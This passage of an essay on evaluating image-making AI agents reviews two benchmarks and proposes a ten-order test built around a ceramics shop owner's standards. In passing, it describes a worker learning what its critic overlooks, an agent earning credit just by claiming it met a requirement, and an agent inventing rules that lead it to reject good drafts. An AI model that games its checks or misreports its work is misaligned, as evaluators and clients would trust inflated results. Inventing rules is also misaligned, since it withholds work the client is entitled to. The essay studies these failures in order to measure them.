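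However, a critic that checks work only against the brief will miss the same unstated standards as the worker. It would approve a pure white background for the ceramics shop, because the brief's "plain light background" allows it. The critic should also have the owner's record, some approved images and the ones she rejected. It should treat only active standards as requirements. Otherwise it may send back good images because their shadows aren't soft enough, when her preference for soft shadows is only a hypothesis.

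An agency shouldn't use the same critic to guide revisions and to measure how good the agent is. The worker revises until the critic passes the work, so a high pass rate partly shows that the worker has learned what the critic overlooks. People, or at least a different model, should do the final scoring.

### Requirements an agent can find by looking

Whether a client accepts the work depends on how well the agent infers the client's standards and how well it can meet them. Other researchers have tried to test inference by itself, with tasks that are easy once the agent knows what to do. SpecBench, for example, scored agents on how well they predicted a user's answers to questions about software.

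*Implicit Intelligence* tests this with 205 tasks on a simulated phone. In one task, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting them is easy, but each listener would hear only one stereo channel, and the phone's sound balance is set far to the right. A careful agent checks the audio settings, turns on mono sound, centres the balance and makes sure the podcast is still playing.

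Another language model simulates the phone. It follows a written description of what each action does, including rules the agent can't see. For example, switching to mono audio pauses the podcast. Most tasks have three to five conditions, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. The agent can't ask the user anything.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks, although it met 72.7% of the conditions in an average task. The pass rate, which is the stricter score, is closer to a client's experience, because a picture that meets three of the shop owner's four standards still needs fixing.

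Newer versions weren't always better. GPT-5 had a pass rate of 44.9%, compared with 20.5% for GPT-5.1 and 33.7% for GPT-5.2. A client whose agency upgrades its model therefore shouldn't assume the new one will notice more. Giving models more time to reason raised the pass rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

These scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers made the tasks harder and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. All the models tested are also old now.

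The mistakes are more useful than the scores. In 156 partly successful attempts where the agent could have found the missing information, the researchers noticed three patterns, each with an equivalent in the shop:

- Agents acted without looking around first. An image agent might never open the web page that shows the shape of the banner.
- They switched on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on. An agent might correct the colour of a glaze and then save the file in a format that changes it.
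- They changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. An agent might keep December's dark background in January.

The test is a good model for constraints of use, such as the banner, because the agent can find the missing information by looking. It covers taste less well, because another person had to agree that a reasonable user would expect each requirement.

### Requirements that carry over between sessions

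*π-BENCH* (2026) follows five simulated users over a longer period: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a finance worker. The agent does 20 tasks for each user, in order and in the same set of files. The 100 tasks contain 524 hidden requirements. Some apply to one task, while others carry over to later tasks, such as a file-naming convention the user established weeks earlier. Each user's series includes six groups of two or three tasks that depend closely on one another.

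After each reply, the simulated user checks which requirements the agent has dealt with. Every requirement ends up in one of three groups:

- The agent met it without being told.
- The agent asked a specific question about it. "Anything else?" doesn't count.
- The agent did neither, so the user had to bring it up.

The proactivity score is the share of requirements in the first two groups:

$$\text{Proactivity} = \frac{\text{met without being told} + \text{asked about}}{\text{all hidden requirements}}$$

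A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the agent has fulfilled by the end. The table gives percentages for five of the nine models. The last three columns count all requirements equally, while the proactivity score is an average over tasks, so the figures don't add up exactly.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Met without being told | Asked about | User had to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
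| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 12.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 10.5 | 26.4 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 11.3 | 38.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 45.9 |

Kimi K2.5 completed nearly as much as Qwen3.6 Plus, but its users had to explain much more. A client who saw only the finished work would hardly notice this difference. The nine models differed mostly in how much they inferred, and all of them asked about only 8 to 12% of the requirements.

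To test whether the models had learned from earlier sessions, the researchers took the last task in each closely connected group and ran it again without the tasks before it. Across three models, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points, but completeness fell by only 2.5 because the simulated user supplied whatever the agent no longer knew. An agency that measures only accepted work could therefore fail to notice that its agent forgets everything between sessions, because the client keeps repeating her standards.

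The proactivity score has some weaknesses as a measure for commissions. An agent gets as much credit for asking a question as for inferring the answer correctly, so the score doesn't reflect the time a client spends answering. The model that decided whether an agent had met a requirement was told to "fully trust the assistant's wording", so an agent might get credit for merely saying it had used warm grey. GPT-5.4 played the users and did the scoring, and it also came first on proactivity. But when human experts reviewed 120 task records, they disagreed with only 1.5% of the decisions about hidden requirements.

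None of the five users orders pictures. The marketer is closest to the ceramics shop, and the models did relatively well with that user. GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% on proactivity and 67.1% on completeness.

### A test of ten orders

These tests measure acceptance, inference and memory, but none tracks a client's standards across a series of creative orders. The test proposed below is meant to do so by combining measures from published work, but nobody has run it.

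1. The testers give each simulated client a hidden list of 12 standards: four trade standards, five house standards and three matters of taste.
2. They give the agent 30 approved images that follow the list. The images also share six accidental features that the client doesn't care about, such as shadows that always fall to the left.
3. They create the clients in pairs with opposite preferences. If one client rejects hands, the other wants them. An agent that relies on popular choices will then fail one of the two.
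4. The client orders ten images a month for ten months, with a brief of a few words. The first seven orders are for pots, the eighth introduces aprons, and the last two mix both.
5. The client comments on some mistakes, quietly fixes others and occasionally approves a batch without looking. The testers record every mistake, whether or not the client mentions it. Logs from real clients should set how often each reaction occurs, because simulated clients are otherwise too helpful.
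6. Each agent goes through the ten orders twice. The second time, the testers erase its memory after every order.

The next table gives invented results for two agents with the same client, assuming the client needs three minutes to fix a faulty image.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that met every standard, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| The same, with memory erased after each order | 79 | 43 |
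| Standards broken in the first order, out of 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Corrected standards broken again | 14 of 18 chances | 3 of 38 chances |
| Questions asked over ten orders | 1 | 8 |
| Edit cost of the first and tenth orders, in minutes | 6 and 6 | 18 and 0 |
| Standards kept in the first apron order, out of the 8 that carry over | 6 | 7 |
| Rules invented from the 6 accidental features | 0 | 3 |

Agents A and B had equal total output, but A made eight good images in every order, while B started with four and ended with ten. A test with one order would favour A, but a client who plans to keep ordering would be better off with B. The second row shows how much of each result came from learning. Without its memory, A did nearly as well as before, so it had learned almost nothing from this client.

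**Violations on the first order** show what skill and knowledge an agent already has and what it learns from the archive. Testers should report them by type, because breaking a trade standard shows a lack of skill or knowledge, while missing a preference that neither the brief nor the archive reveals is the agent's fault only if it had a good opportunity to ask.

The most direct measure of learning is how often an agent repeats a mistake after the client has corrected it. Testers should count both the repeats and the later orders in which the same standard applied, because an agent that gets more corrections also has more opportunities to ignore one. Agent A repeated a corrected mistake in 78% of those orders, and Agent B in 8%.

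**Questions** are hard to judge by number alone, since eight could be too many or too few. It helps to record how many of them uncovered a standard, as ReqElicitGym does, and how much of the client's time they took. If each takes her a minute, B's seven extra questions take seven minutes over the whole test. By the tenth order, she was spending six more minutes a month editing A's work than B's, so by the twelfth, B would have saved her the time its extra questions took.

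Editing time also needs to be measured separately for each order. The client spent an hour in total editing each agent's work, but that total hides that B made nearly all its mistakes in the early months.

**Transfer** shows whether an agent has learned what a standard covers. A preference for warm grey should carry over from mugs to aprons, but a rule about where the handle points should not. The testers should also count the standards that an agent applies to aprons by mistake, because an agent that applies every standard everywhere could otherwise score high on transfer.

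**Invented rules** don't affect the other measures much. If agent B always makes the shadows fall to the left, the client accepts the pictures because she doesn't care which way the shadows fall. To find such rules, the testers can show the agent finished images that differ from the archive only in accidental features and ask which ones this client would reject. B wrongly rejected images for three of the six features. It would throw away good drafts, and it might refuse to light a pot from the side that shows its glaze best. Reading the agent's notes isn't enough, because a model can follow a rule it never wrote down.

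#### Scoring and sample size

Scoring should use a list of the client's specific standards instead of the broad question that the automated judge failed on. A program can measure the background colour and the crop, and a person can see at a glance whether a picture includes a hand. A professional should also look at each order and say whether the pictures are good enough to publish, because work can satisfy every item on the list and still be poor. The professional should apply the general standards of the trade, since the list already covers the client's.

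One client isn't enough to compare two agents, and a thousand images for the same client would hardly help, just as twelve photographs from one morning count as one observation. Suppose the rate of repeated mistakes has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points from client to client. The average over 25 clients then has a margin of error of about 10 points:

$$1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{25}} \approx 9.8$$

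With 100 clients, the margin falls to about 5 points. Using that many is practical when the clients are simulated, although people would have to check a sample of the pictures. If developers also use the test for training, they should reserve some clients and their lists for the final measurement.

A fixed list of standards can't represent a client who discovers a standard on seeing a draft. The testers could borrow from DiscoverLLM and leave one or two standards inactive until a relevant picture appears. If the client first sees a hand in the third order, the dislike of hands would start to count then, and the agent should lose points only for later hands.

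#### Trying it with a real client

Real clients don't provide a list of their standards, but an agency can still measure whether an agent has learned them. Each month, it can have the agent make some pictures twice, once with the client's record and once without it. The client then chooses between the two versions without knowing which is which.

Suppose the shop owner compares four pairs a month for ten months and chooses the version made with her record 28 times out of 40. If the record made no difference, a count at least this high would occur less than 1% of the time. If she chooses that version only 21 times, the agency has little reason to think the record is helping. The comparisons take the owner a few minutes a month, and the agent can add the pictures she turns down to her record.
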